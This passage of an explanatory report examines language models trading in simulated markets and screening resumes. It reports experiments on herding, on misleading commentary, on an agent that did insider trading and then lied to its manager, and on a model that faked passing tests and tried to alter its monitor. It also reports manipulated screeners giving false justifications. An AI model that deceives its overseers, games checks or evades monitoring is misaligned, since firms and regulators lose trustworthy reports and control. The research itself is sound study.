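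Their theory suggests that mixing models can help, up to a point. It divides the remainder into a part common to one family of models, a part common to all traders in the same circumstances, and a part specific to each trader. Suppose these make up 30, 20 and 50 per cent of the variance. If all traders use one family, the floor is 50 per cent of the variance of a single trader. If they divide evenly among three unrelated families, the floor falls to 20 + 30/3 = 30 per cent. Adding more families cannot bring it below 20 per cent, because all traders still face the same circumstances. In the simulated market, the main shared circumstance was that all agents started with the same portfolio and ran out of cash or shares at similar moments. Real firms hold different portfolios, so this source of correlation comes partly from the simulation's design.

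### Trading on accurate signals

In the second experiment, language models traded a single asset alongside a market maker and noise traders. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. The agents saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and an imprecise signal of the true value. Each market contained only one kind of model, and the researchers ran each set-up five times with different random draws.

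They measured tracking error, the average distance between price and true value. It fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. The size of the models' corrections helps to explain this. In each round, the price moved by the average net order times a factor δ, which is small in a liquid market. If all traders use the same model and remainders are ignored, then

new gap = (1 − δλ) × old gap.

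With δ = 0.1 and λ = 1.25, a $20 gap shrinks to $17.50 after one round and to about $5.30 after ten. With λ = 1.51, it shrinks to about $3.90 after ten. But larger corrections can overshoot in a thin market. With δ = 1.5, a λ of 1.51 would turn a $20 gap into one of more than $25 in the other direction, and the price would swing more widely each round until traders ran out of cash or shares.

| Model | λ | Tracking error when all traders used it |
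|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

Although Sonnet scored highest of the three models on both general tests, it was the worst at keeping the price accurate because it traded the most cautiously. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result shows that a more capable model is not always more useful to a market.

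### Trading on misleading commentary

The third experiment added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read in every round. In one version, the commentary was generic and conflicting. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate. The researchers raised the models' share of the market from zero to 100 per cent in steps of 20 percentage points, with three runs per set-up.

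With the generic commentary, the models still tracked the asset's value better than noise traders did, and every order they placed pushed the price towards that value. With the misleading commentary, tracking error rose as the models' share of the market grew. When language models did all the trading, the error was five to seven times as high as in a market of only noise traders.

The agents often traded in the wrong direction. When the true value jumped to $120 and the price was still near $100, they should have bought. But an agent that believed the commentary would estimate the value at roughly $92 to $96 and sell. The share of orders in the right direction was only 68 per cent for the Gemini model, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet. Adding more agents did not help because they had all read the same eight comments.

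The test was severe because the false commentary was unanimous, never stopped and contained explicit trading instructions. The experiment therefore partly measures whether models obey instructions they find in the news. The noise traders could not be misled because they did not read anything. Ross and colleagues did not include a group of human traders, which would have been a more informative comparison.

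The exact multiple is uncertain because each set-up was run only three times, although an effect this large is unlikely to be chance. A greater limitation is that the researchers imposed the true value from outside the market. In a real market nobody knows the true value, and a falling price can change it, for example by making it harder for a company to raise money. The simulated market maker also kept quoting at a fixed spread throughout, whereas many real market makers withdrew on 6 May 2010, so a real market might have done worse. On the other hand, real investors who did not believe the commentary could have made money by buying what the agents were selling.

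### Bubbles without false news

Language models can also move a price away from an asset's value without anyone misleading them. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) adapted a classic 1988 experiment in which human volunteers produced price bubbles. They ran it with 14 language models. Most markets had 20 agents running on the same model, while others had 24 agents split evenly between two models.

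Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 periods after three practice periods. Cash earned 5 per cent interest per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 units with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. At the end, the experimenters bought back all shares at a fixed price. A share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 units throughout, since 14 units of cash would also earn 0.7 in interest. The agents knew how the dividend was set and could have calculated this value.

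In some markets, prices nevertheless rose into a bubble. Like human investors, the agents expected recent price changes to continue, and they tended to sell shares that had gained value while keeping those that had lost it. But the agents' trades closely followed their forecasts, whereas people often fail to act on their own. During bubbles, agents wrote in their notes before trading that they planned to follow the trend or to profit from the bubble by selling before prices fell.

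Ouyang and Sui's results probably differ from those of Ross and colleagues' second experiment because the agents received different information. Ross and colleagues' agents saw a direct signal of the asset's value and traded towards it. Ouyang and Sui's agents had to work out the value themselves, and could also speculate about other agents' behaviour over 20 periods. Real investors are closer to Ouyang and Sui's agents, but don't even have a fixed dividend rule from which to calculate value.

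Ouyang and Sui shrank the bubbles by adding instructions that discouraged these habits, and enlarged the bubbles with instructions that encouraged them. They suggest that regulators could use such instructions as "cognitive guardrails". The instructions are easy to add, but a firm that profits from following trends would have a reason to write the opposite ones, and a regulator would need access to the firm's private instructions to notice.

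### An agent that hid its reasons

An agent can do harm even when acting alone. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and co-authors at Apollo Research had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, trade shares for an imaginary firm. The firm was doing badly and its managers wanted better results, but they had made clear that they did not accept insider trading. A colleague then sent the model a tip about an unannounced merger.

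The model often bought the shares and told its manager that it had acted on ordinary market analysis. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said it had not. Nobody had told it to break the rule or lie. The researchers had designed the situation to tempt the model, so the experiment showed that such behaviour was possible but did not measure how often it would occur at a real firm.

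GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later research has not resolved the concern. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, summarises findings that language models under pressure can leave out relevant details and play down risks while appearing to comply. It also describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model learned to make programming tests appear successful without doing the work. The model then concealed this and tried to alter the code that monitored it. The experiment did not involve trading, but a trading firm that judges an agent by its reported results would face the same problem.

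Such tests are also harder to interpret with newer models. According to the AFM, a model may sometimes comply because it recognises that it is being evaluated. If a newer model declines to use the inside tip in a repeat of the 2023 experiment, it may be more honest or may have recognised a well-known test.

### How far language models trade real money

Professional firms appear to make little use of language models to place trades. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports on a survey of about 730 EU firms in the third quarter of 2025. The firms described 836 uses of AI, 429 of which were in production. Ten concerned algorithmic trading and three concerned high-frequency trading, though these 13 might not involve language models. The firms mostly used AI to draft and summarise documents, process data and write code. They classed 5 per cent of all uses as highly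 autonomous.

The survey may miss much of the relevant activity. It received 319 responses from Portugal and Malta but only eight from the Netherlands, where several large high-frequency firms are based. A Dutch survey gives a different impression of AI in general. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026), a law firm's summary, 53 per cent of the 323 firms that the AFM examined already used AI or planned to within a year, and proprietary traders were among the leaders. But "AI" here covers far more than language models. The AFM considers machine learning widespread in algorithmic trading, where firms typically use it to forecast short-term price movements.

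*AI in Trading* (2026) is a review by FMSB, a standards body that market firms run. It reports that FMSB's members knew of no generative AI, which includes language models, in direct trading. They mostly used simpler forms of AI in small parts of larger systems, for example to forecast the volume that an execution algorithm should expect. Price limits, maximum order sizes and position limits sat outside the AI, which could not override them.

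The AFM also says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is "not widespread". Its bibliography lists the ESMA survey and the FMSB review, and the Bank of England also relies on the FMSB review, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. FMSB's members also have an interest in presenting their controls as adequate.

Small investors may be adopting trading agents faster than professional firms. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure from the US broker Robinhood of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. The paper does not establish how much money these accounts hold or how often a person approves the trades. If the figure is right, surveys of professional firms are the wrong place to look for early signs of trouble.

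*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies, 80 of which tested a system's trades in a simulation, on past data, in a benchmark or in live trading. Only 47 of the 80 explicitly accounted for transaction costs, which can easily turn an apparent profit into a loss. Good results in such studies are therefore weak evidence that firms are about to let language models trade on their own.

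### What regulators warn of

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could worsen market stress if they respond in the same way to the same trigger. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) adds that the danger would be greater if agents' objectives drifted from those their operators set. She says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

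Her evidence for the present is the FMSB review. For herding, she points to a project announced less than four weeks before her speech. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which the Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, will compare language models with rule-based portfolio managers. The announcement contained no results. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank of England had already told Parliament in April that it was testing for herding through scenarios and simulations. It was responding to a committee of MPs that had accused it of waiting to see what happened.

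In April 2026, the AFM gave a broader warning. It fears that firms with similar models and data will act together under stress, and that false information will spread through their programs. It cites a false post on X in April 2025 claiming that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent, then fell back when the White House denied the story.

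The AFM attributes this swing partly to trading models that took in the rumour. This explanation is plausible, but the AFM gives no trading records to show how much of the buying came from programs, let alone from language models. Human traders also had reason to react, and false rumours moved markets long before computerised trading. The AFM calls its study exploratory and treats trading between autonomous agents as hypothetical. Both regulators argue soundly that correlated agents could cause trouble, but neither has evidence that this has happened in a real market.

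### Kill switches for AI agents

Breeden also asks whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She compares them to circuit breakers and kill switches. EU and UK rules already require each algorithmic trading firm to have its own kill switch, but a switch for the whole market would be new.

If that switch stopped only AI agents, an exchange would first have to know which orders came from them. The AFM suggests that every agent able to place, change or cancel orders should have a named person or firm behind it, and that any agents it creates should inherit its regulatory status. This would make it easier to identify whom to contact. But a switch that removed all agents at once would also remove their bids, as happened in 2010 when market makers' programs paused. Halting trading for everyone avoids both problems, and exchanges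 already know how to do it.

More evidence supports limits on a single firm or account. Wang and Saxena asked three recent language models to manage one share position. All three sold everything after reading a fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that, in 2000, wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes.

The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. One fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because each sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived almost together. Even without a fake headline, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a simulated crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large shares did not start in any of 300 headline runs. Two other measures removed both effects: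 an automatic halt that froze orders without input from the language model, and strict loss limits set outside the model.

A trading agent needs a halt that bypasses the language model because the model takes time to produce an answer, and that answer may be wrong for the same reason as the original trade. An agent misled by a fake headline will probably still answer that selling is justified if a supervisor asks it to reconsider. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a halt that bypasses the model. Code had been released for seven of the designs, and none of it enforced a loss limit outside the model. These are academic designs, and the professional systems in the FMSB review do have outside limits. An amateur who connects one of the published designs to a brokerage account would have only the broker's checks, which may let the agent sell everything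 in the account.

The size of the simulated crashes depends on assuming that hundreds of agents read the same headline at once and sell everything. In a real market, some agents would read it later, have nothing to sell or follow different instructions. The case for outside limits does not depend on the size of the crash.

### The three questions

A trading firm can foresee what kind of failure to expect, and can do more to measure it than firms could in 2010. Rivals' algorithms were private then, but anyone can now pay to query the main commercial language models. A firm can give several of them the same fake headline and count how many sell. It still can't see which models its rivals use, what instructions and data they supply, or how much money those models trade. It can therefore forecast the direction of a price move more easily than its size.

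The experiments differ in whether the agents followed their specification. The agents that read the misleading commentary were supposed to trade on the information in front of them, and they largely did. Their specification was at fault because it let them treat unverified comments as reliable, and the resulting price was an interaction failure. In Scheurer's experiment, the model broke an explicit rule and then gave a false account of what it had done, which is much more serious than a poor choice of inputs.

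The simulated markets contain no staff, so they can't show whether an operator would notice a problem and act in time. They do suggest that this would be hard, because when many agents share a mistake, the falling price seems to confirm each agent's judgment. A firm could contain its own losses with a loss limit outside the model, but as in May 2010, only the exchange could halt the fall in the market.

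How quickly a firm catches an agent that lies about its trades depends on what the firm checks. The tip the agent traded on and the purchase it made would both be in the firm's records. A compliance officer who compared them could stop the agent the same day, but a manager who relied on the agent's reports might not find out until a regulator asked about the trade.

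## Controlled tests of resume-screening tools

Controlled tests are easier to run on screening tools than on trading programs, because a resume doesn't react to the test as a market does. A researcher can submit the same resume twice, or two copies that differ in one detail, and compare the scores. The score should change if the detail is relevant to the job and stay the same otherwise. The best recent language models usually pass such tests when one applicant is clearly better than another. They do less well when applicants are similarly qualified, and the result can then vary between runs, or with the order of the resumes or the kind of answer the employer asks for.

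### Amazon's abandoned ranking tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Five anonymous people who knew the project told Reuters that the team had built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on resumes Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*).

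Amazon's models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as programming languages. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges and resumes that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon had noticed the problem by 2015 and edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but it could not rule out that the models would use other signs of an applicant's sex.

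Amazon's tool is best known for its bias, but it also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Removing the bias would therefore not have made it useful. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations.

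### How a stability audit works

A tool is *unstable* if it gives different outputs for the same case when the run, file format or order of presentation changes. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) measured instability in two commercial products, Crystal and Humantic AI. Both infer an applicant's personality from a resume or LinkedIn profile and let employers rank applicants by the result.

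An auditor first identifies differences between resumes that the vendor treats as irrelevant. If employers can compare an applicant who sent a PDF with one who sent plain text, the vendor is assuming that format does not affect the score. To test this, the auditor collects real resumes, makes a second version of each that differs only in format, and decides in advance how large a difference in scores is acceptable. The tool then scores both versions, and the auditor compares the scores.

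Rhea and colleagues mainly compared the order in which the two sets ranked the applicants. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Without ties, the formula for *n* applicants is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

If the second and third of five applicants swap places and the others keep theirs, the squared changes in rank sum to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Rhea and colleagues used 0.90 as the minimum for a test that affects individuals and 0.95 as the desirable standard, taking both figures from a textbook on psychological measurement.

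The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, 89 of whom supplied resumes. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the personality traits that each tool scores.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the resume | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of a resume | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
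| LinkedIn link added to the resume | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Same input about a month later | No change | 0.96 to 0.998 |

File format affected only Crystal. In two cases, an applicant's score for "Steadiness" was about 30 from a plain-text resume and about 60 from a PDF, while in two others the PDF roughly halved it. These rises and falls cancelled out, so the median score hardly changed, and an audit that compared only averages would have missed the problem.

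Humantic AI handled different formats well but appeared to ignore the resume when it found a LinkedIn link. It also stored which e-mail address belonged to which profile. When the researchers later submitted a blank page containing only a previously used address, it returned the same personality as before. The figures for added links are less certain than the others because the researchers ran the two versions about four months apart, and some profiles may have changed in between.

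These results concern personality scores in 2020 and 2021, not hiring decisions, and the applicants were unusually similar. They are still enough to reject the vendors' assumption that employers could compare scores from different sources. Passing a stability audit would have proved much less, because a tool can be perfectly stable and still useless, for example if it ranks applicants by the length of their surnames.

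### Scores and shortlist decisions

An employer using a language model also has to choose what kind of judgment to ask for. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested the effect of this choice on four models that anyone can download. They took 14 job descriptions from India, in fields that included software, law and medicine. For each job, a language model wrote a baseline resume that met every requirement and no more. The researchers then produced seven weaker versions, each missing one to three required qualifications, and seven stronger ones with preferred qualifications added. This gave 210 resumes, and each model judged every resume 20 times.

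They asked for six kinds of judgment:

- a decision to shortlist or reject
- a category from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist of which qualifications are present
- a choice between two resumes
- a ranking of four resumes.

The next table shows how many of the 14 jobs had a model judge the resume less favourably after required qualifications were removed. For shortlisting, this means the model shortlisted the weaker version less often over repeated runs.

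| Model | Shortlisting, one removed | Score, one removed | Shortlisting, three removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the scores. Any fall in the average score counts as correct, even a tenth of a point, so random variation alone would produce a correct result in about half of the jobs. A model that shortlists both versions every time gets no credit. But chance cannot explain 14 correct results out of 14, and some of the falls were large. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score dropped from 72.0 to 59.5 when the resume no longer met three requirements, yet the model shortlisted both versions in every run.

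An employer that uses scores has to choose a cut-off, and models use the scale differently. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlist decisions and found 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two. An employer that keeps its cut-off at 70 and changes models may therefore change who gets through, even if both models rank the applicants in the same order. A cut-off can also match a model's decisions and still be a poor choice. MiniMax's 53, for example, would admit the engineer who lacked three requirements.

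A single score also does not show how much each qualification counted. The software job description required both database experience and experience of automated testing, but GPT-OSS took off nearly 20 points when the database experience was missing and less than 4 when the testing experience was. DeepSeek's score rose by about 2 points when the testing experience was removed. An employer may well care more about databases, but it did not choose these weights.

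A checklist would let the employer decide how much each qualification counts, provided the model fills it in correctly. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their success in detecting missing ones ranged from 26 per cent for MiniMax to 87 per cent for DeepSeek.

The order that the study treats as correct is also somewhat uncertain. Experts who compared pairs of the resumes agreed with it in only about 80 per cent of 186 judgments, even though the researchers had highlighted the edits for them.

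### Decisions and stated reasons

Roy and colleagues tested whether a recruiter could catch a bad decision by reading the model's reasons for it when someone had tried to manipulate the model. They found that models sometimes followed instructions from people with no authority to give them, and that explicit permission rules reduced this to varying degrees. The manipulation reversed the decision in 93 of 2,191 comparisons, and in all 93 the model's justification contained a new fault. In one example, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" and gave a matching explanation.

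In all 93 comparisons where the model wrongly reversed a sound decision, the justification was also faulty. This is unsurprising, because the reasons for such a reversal must either misdescribe the resume or contradict the new decision. In the other 2,098 comparisons the decision stayed the same, and only 8 had a new fault in the justification. Roy and colleagues conclude that decisions and justifications "often" diverge, but these faults appeared in under 5 per cent of all comparisons, and they resulted from deliberate attacks rather than everyday screening. The more important finding for employers is that a model can produce a false but coherent explanation, so recruiters need to compare the reasons with the resume itself.

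### An applicant close to the cut-off

Language models can give different answers to the same question. A setting called "temperature" controls how random the answers are, and developers can reduce the variation by setting it to zero. Roy and colleagues did this but still ran each resume 20 times, because some variation can remain.

Suppose an applicant's score averages 72 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 4, and the employer's cut-off is 70. The standard deviation is an assumption for the example. If the scores follow a bell curve, the applicant passes whenever the score is no more than half a standard deviation below average:

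chance of passing = Φ((72 − 70)/4) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%.

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the average. Two independent runs disagree if one passes the applicant and the other does not, which can happen in two ways:

chance of disagreement = 2 × 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 43%.

The employer normally runs the tool once, so nobody sees that its results can differ between runs. The applicant has a 31 per cent chance of rejection and, if rejected, would probably have passed on another run.

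| Average score | Chance of passing | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | 1% |
| 66 | 16% | 27% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 72 | 69% | 43% |
| 74 | 84% | 27% |
| 80 | 99% | 1% |

The same variation hardly affects applicants who are ten points from the cut-off. Its overall effect depends on how many applicants are near the cut-off, and a popular vacancy can have hundreds of them. The employer could average 16 independent runs, which cuts the standard deviation to 1 and raises this applicant's chance of passing to 98 per cent. However, averaging reduces only random variation. If a badly read PDF consistently lowers an applicant's score by four points, averaging makes the wrong result more certain.

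### The order of the resumes

Comparing applicants with each other avoids the need for a cut-off but introduces a new source of instability, the order in which the resumes are presented. In Roy and colleagues' tests, all four models chose the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. The difference was 58 per cent with Nemotron and 45 per cent with DeepSeek. When the stronger resume came first, these two models chose it less than half the time, though some of the other comparisons may have been ties. With four resumes, the strongest did best when it was presented last.

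Other researchers have found the opposite preference. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a study by the Manhattan Institute think tank, reports that most models tended to choose the first-listed candidate. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found an advantage for the first-listed candidate, of about a tenth of a position in a list of four. The studies used different models and instructions, so an employer can't assume the effect always runs in one direction or correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

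Shuffling the resumes gives each applicant an equal chance at the favored position, but each applicant's result still depends partly on luck. With two resumes, it is better to run the tool twice, once in each order, and send the pair to a recruiter if the results differ. Larger groups require many more runs, since four resumes have 24 possible orders.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

A stable and sensitive model can still pick the wrong person. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick the right one, using pairs of resumes in which one applicant had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one, two or three more. Roy and colleagues later built their resumes in a similar way. Castleman and colleagues also made pairs with equal qualifications but different demographic details. A good screener should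 choose the better applicant in the unequal pairs and decline to choose in the equal ones.

The results for four of their nine models show why both tests are necessary. The figures are for software jobs, and those for unequal pairs are averages across differences of one, two and three qualifications.

| Model | Chose the better applicant | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
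| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

The larger Llama model looks excellent on equal pairs, but it also declined to choose in many pairs where one applicant was better. The smaller one chose an applicant in most pairs, whether or not one was better. For most models, the great majority of errors on unequal pairs were refusals to choose. If a recruiter takes over, refusals are easier to correct than wrong choices, but a tool that must rank applicants cannot leave such pairs undecided.

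When two applicants differed by a single qualification, GPT-5 chose the better one in 83 to 90 per cent of pairs, depending on which model had written the resumes. When they differed by three, it did so in 98 or 99 per cent. Castleman and colleagues suspect that small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs, which would make the single-qualification test more realistic. Accuracy also fell by about 9 percentage points on average when they used anonymised real resumes from an online forum.

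The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Larger and newer ones generally did better, so later models may make fewer such errors. A more lasting limitation is that the method covers only pairs in which one applicant has every qualification the other has. Recruiters more often have to weigh one applicant's longer experience against another's better degree, and those choices have no established right answer.

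### Why audits disagree about demographic bias

Most bias audits adapt the correspondence study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then count the replies. Audits of language models have produced contradictory findings. Vohra and Ravikiran list some in which models favoured women and minority applicants and others in which models penalised minorities, even among studies that presented applicants one at a time.

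One proposed explanation was the form of the question. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test before collecting data, so they could not pick out the most striking result afterwards. Five language models released in 2026 or shortly before judged 12 profiles in each field under 40 names.

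The researchers did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, 36 tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about two false positives even if no bias existed. In hiring, Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher than white-associated ones on a scale from 1 to 5, but their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower.

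Vohra and Ravikiran also tested how small a bias their method could detect by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. For hiring, a larger sample let them rule out a penalty of more than about a twentieth of a ranking position for Black-associated names. This is good evidence against a large average effect of names in these five models, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Names are also a weak signal of race, and the result may not carry over to dialect or photographs.

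When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, several models chose women and Black applicants more often, and white men least often. GPT-5 showed almost no such preference. Some of the resumes contained much stronger demographic signals than a name, such as an award from a professional association for a particular demographic group.

Forcing a choice also magnifies small preferences. Suppose a model would score two equally qualified applicants at 80.1 and 80.0. It would give both a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but if it had to choose, it would pick the first applicant every time. A rating audit would find no bias in this model, while a forced-choice audit would find total bias, and both findings would be accurate. The relevant audit for an employer is the one that uses the same kind of question as its own screening.

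Results also differ between models. Roy and colleagues found no significant effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. In a separate test with names common in the United States, they found 29 significant differences between groups, all in Nemotron. Nemotron's median score for one surgeon's resume was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's introduction reports little or no bias in any of the models, which understates the differences found in Nemotron.

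Training may explain part of the variation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit in which researchers changed only names and pronouns, because impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates, were too imprecise. The researchers caution that such results may reflect overcorrection, where developers train models to avoid bias against some groups and push them too far the other way. Castleman and colleagues suggest the same cause, but neither study could observe the training, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

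Faulty comparisons can also create the appearance of bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, one version appeared to lower the ratings of resumes with Black-associated names by 0.32 points. They then found that those names had appeared more often on weaker resumes. When they compared ratings of the same resumes, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

Models may also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one profile under different names and later asked what the request had been for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They gave the same answer equally often when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the identical text may have revealed the test. With profiles of varying quality, the figure fell to 2 per cent. Audits that use obvious copies may therefore measure how a model behaves when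 it recognises a test.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also alter its representation of a concept, such as race or sex, and record whether the decision changes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applies this method to four simulated tasks and reports that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where ordinary tests suggested little or no bias. This shows that the models can react to such attributes. It is weaker evidence that they do so with real resumes, because an artificial change inside the model may be stronger than anything an applicant writes.

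The studies don't establish whether language models in general discriminate in hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran's finding deserves the most weight for recent models and names, because their study had a fixed plan and stated its detection limits. An employer that uses another model, or requires the model to rank candidates, still has to run its own test.

### Wrong rejections

None of these experiments involved real vacancies. An employer's own records can't make up for this, because they contain outcomes only for the people it hired.

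Suppose a tool passes 100 of 1,000 applicants and recruiters find that 60 of them are suitable. The tool missed 20 suitable people if the whole pool contained 80, and 240 if it contained 300. In both cases the employer sees 60 suitable candidates out of 100 and may be equally satisfied.

The employer could find out which case applies by having recruiters assess 100 of the 900 rejected applicants. The sample has to be random, because the applicants just below the cut-off are probably better than the rest. The recruiters would find about 2 suitable people in the first case and about 27 in the second. Their assessments are imperfect, as Castleman and colleagues point out, and real data contain no definitive record of who was best. But even a rough check would distinguish 2 suitable people from 27. The obstacle is the extra work, since employers buy these tools to avoid reading those applications.

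Applicants can't easily supply the missing information. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Dastin that job candidates might never know that an employer had used such a tool. Even those who know may have no way to compare themselves with the people who passed the screening.

Human recruiters also reject good applicants without learning of the mistake. Software makes this problem larger because one fault affects every application the tool screens, and possibly every employer that uses it.

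### Whether human review corrects the tool

Many employers rely on recruiters to catch screening tools' mistakes. HRD's trade article *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. The figure is self-reported and does not measure how long a reviewer spends on each rejection.

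*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such review achieves by asking 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled the quality of the resumes, signalled race through names and affinity group memberships, and set how strongly the AI favoured candidates of a particular race.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or when the AI advising them was unbiased. When the AI was moderately biased, they favoured whichever group it did. When it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the AI did. According to Wilson and colleagues, even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could still be swayed under some conditions.

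The experiment measures how people respond to a biased tool, not how often real tools are that biased. Vohra and Ravikiran found no sign of severe bias in the models they tested. The experiment also provides little evidence about how reviewers respond to gross errors. A reviewer choosing between similar candidates has no strong reason to overrule the AI, but might well object if it recommended someone without a medical degree for a job as a surgeon.

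Still, the result seriously weakens the case for human review as a safeguard against bias. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a person in the loop fall short because people can't adequately recognise and correct the bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that including tests of people's own biases in hiring training may help. An employer could also have recruiters judge some applications before they see the tool's recommendation, since participants without a recommendation showed no racial preference.

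### A field experiment with AI interviewers

The strongest evidence in favour of automation comes from interviews, a later stage of hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, based on the interviews and a standardised test. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025).

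The AI led to 12 per cent more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted that it would do worse. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), a blog post that quotes the abstract, adds that 18 per cent more applicants started work and 17 per cent more were still there after 30 days.

The last figure counts all applicants, including those who never started the job. The share of applicants who started was higher by nearly the same percentage, so the share of starters who stayed was about the same in both groups (1.17/1.18 ≈ 0.99). The figure therefore does not mean that people hired through AI interviews were more loyal. The result still favors AI interviews, because the firm filled more posts and the additional recruits were apparently no more likely to leave in the first month.

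Random assignment makes this study better evidence than a comparison of firms with and without AI, and the study also followed applicants into actual jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* attributes the gain to the AI's interviews, which drew out more of the information that matters for hiring. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical glitches disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice still picked the AI.

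The AI in this experiment collected information and people made the decision, whereas a resume screener usually reduces the number of applicants a recruiter learns anything about. The study supports automated interviews for similar jobs, but because all the applicants had already passed an initial screening, it can't show whether that screening rejected the right people.

### The three questions

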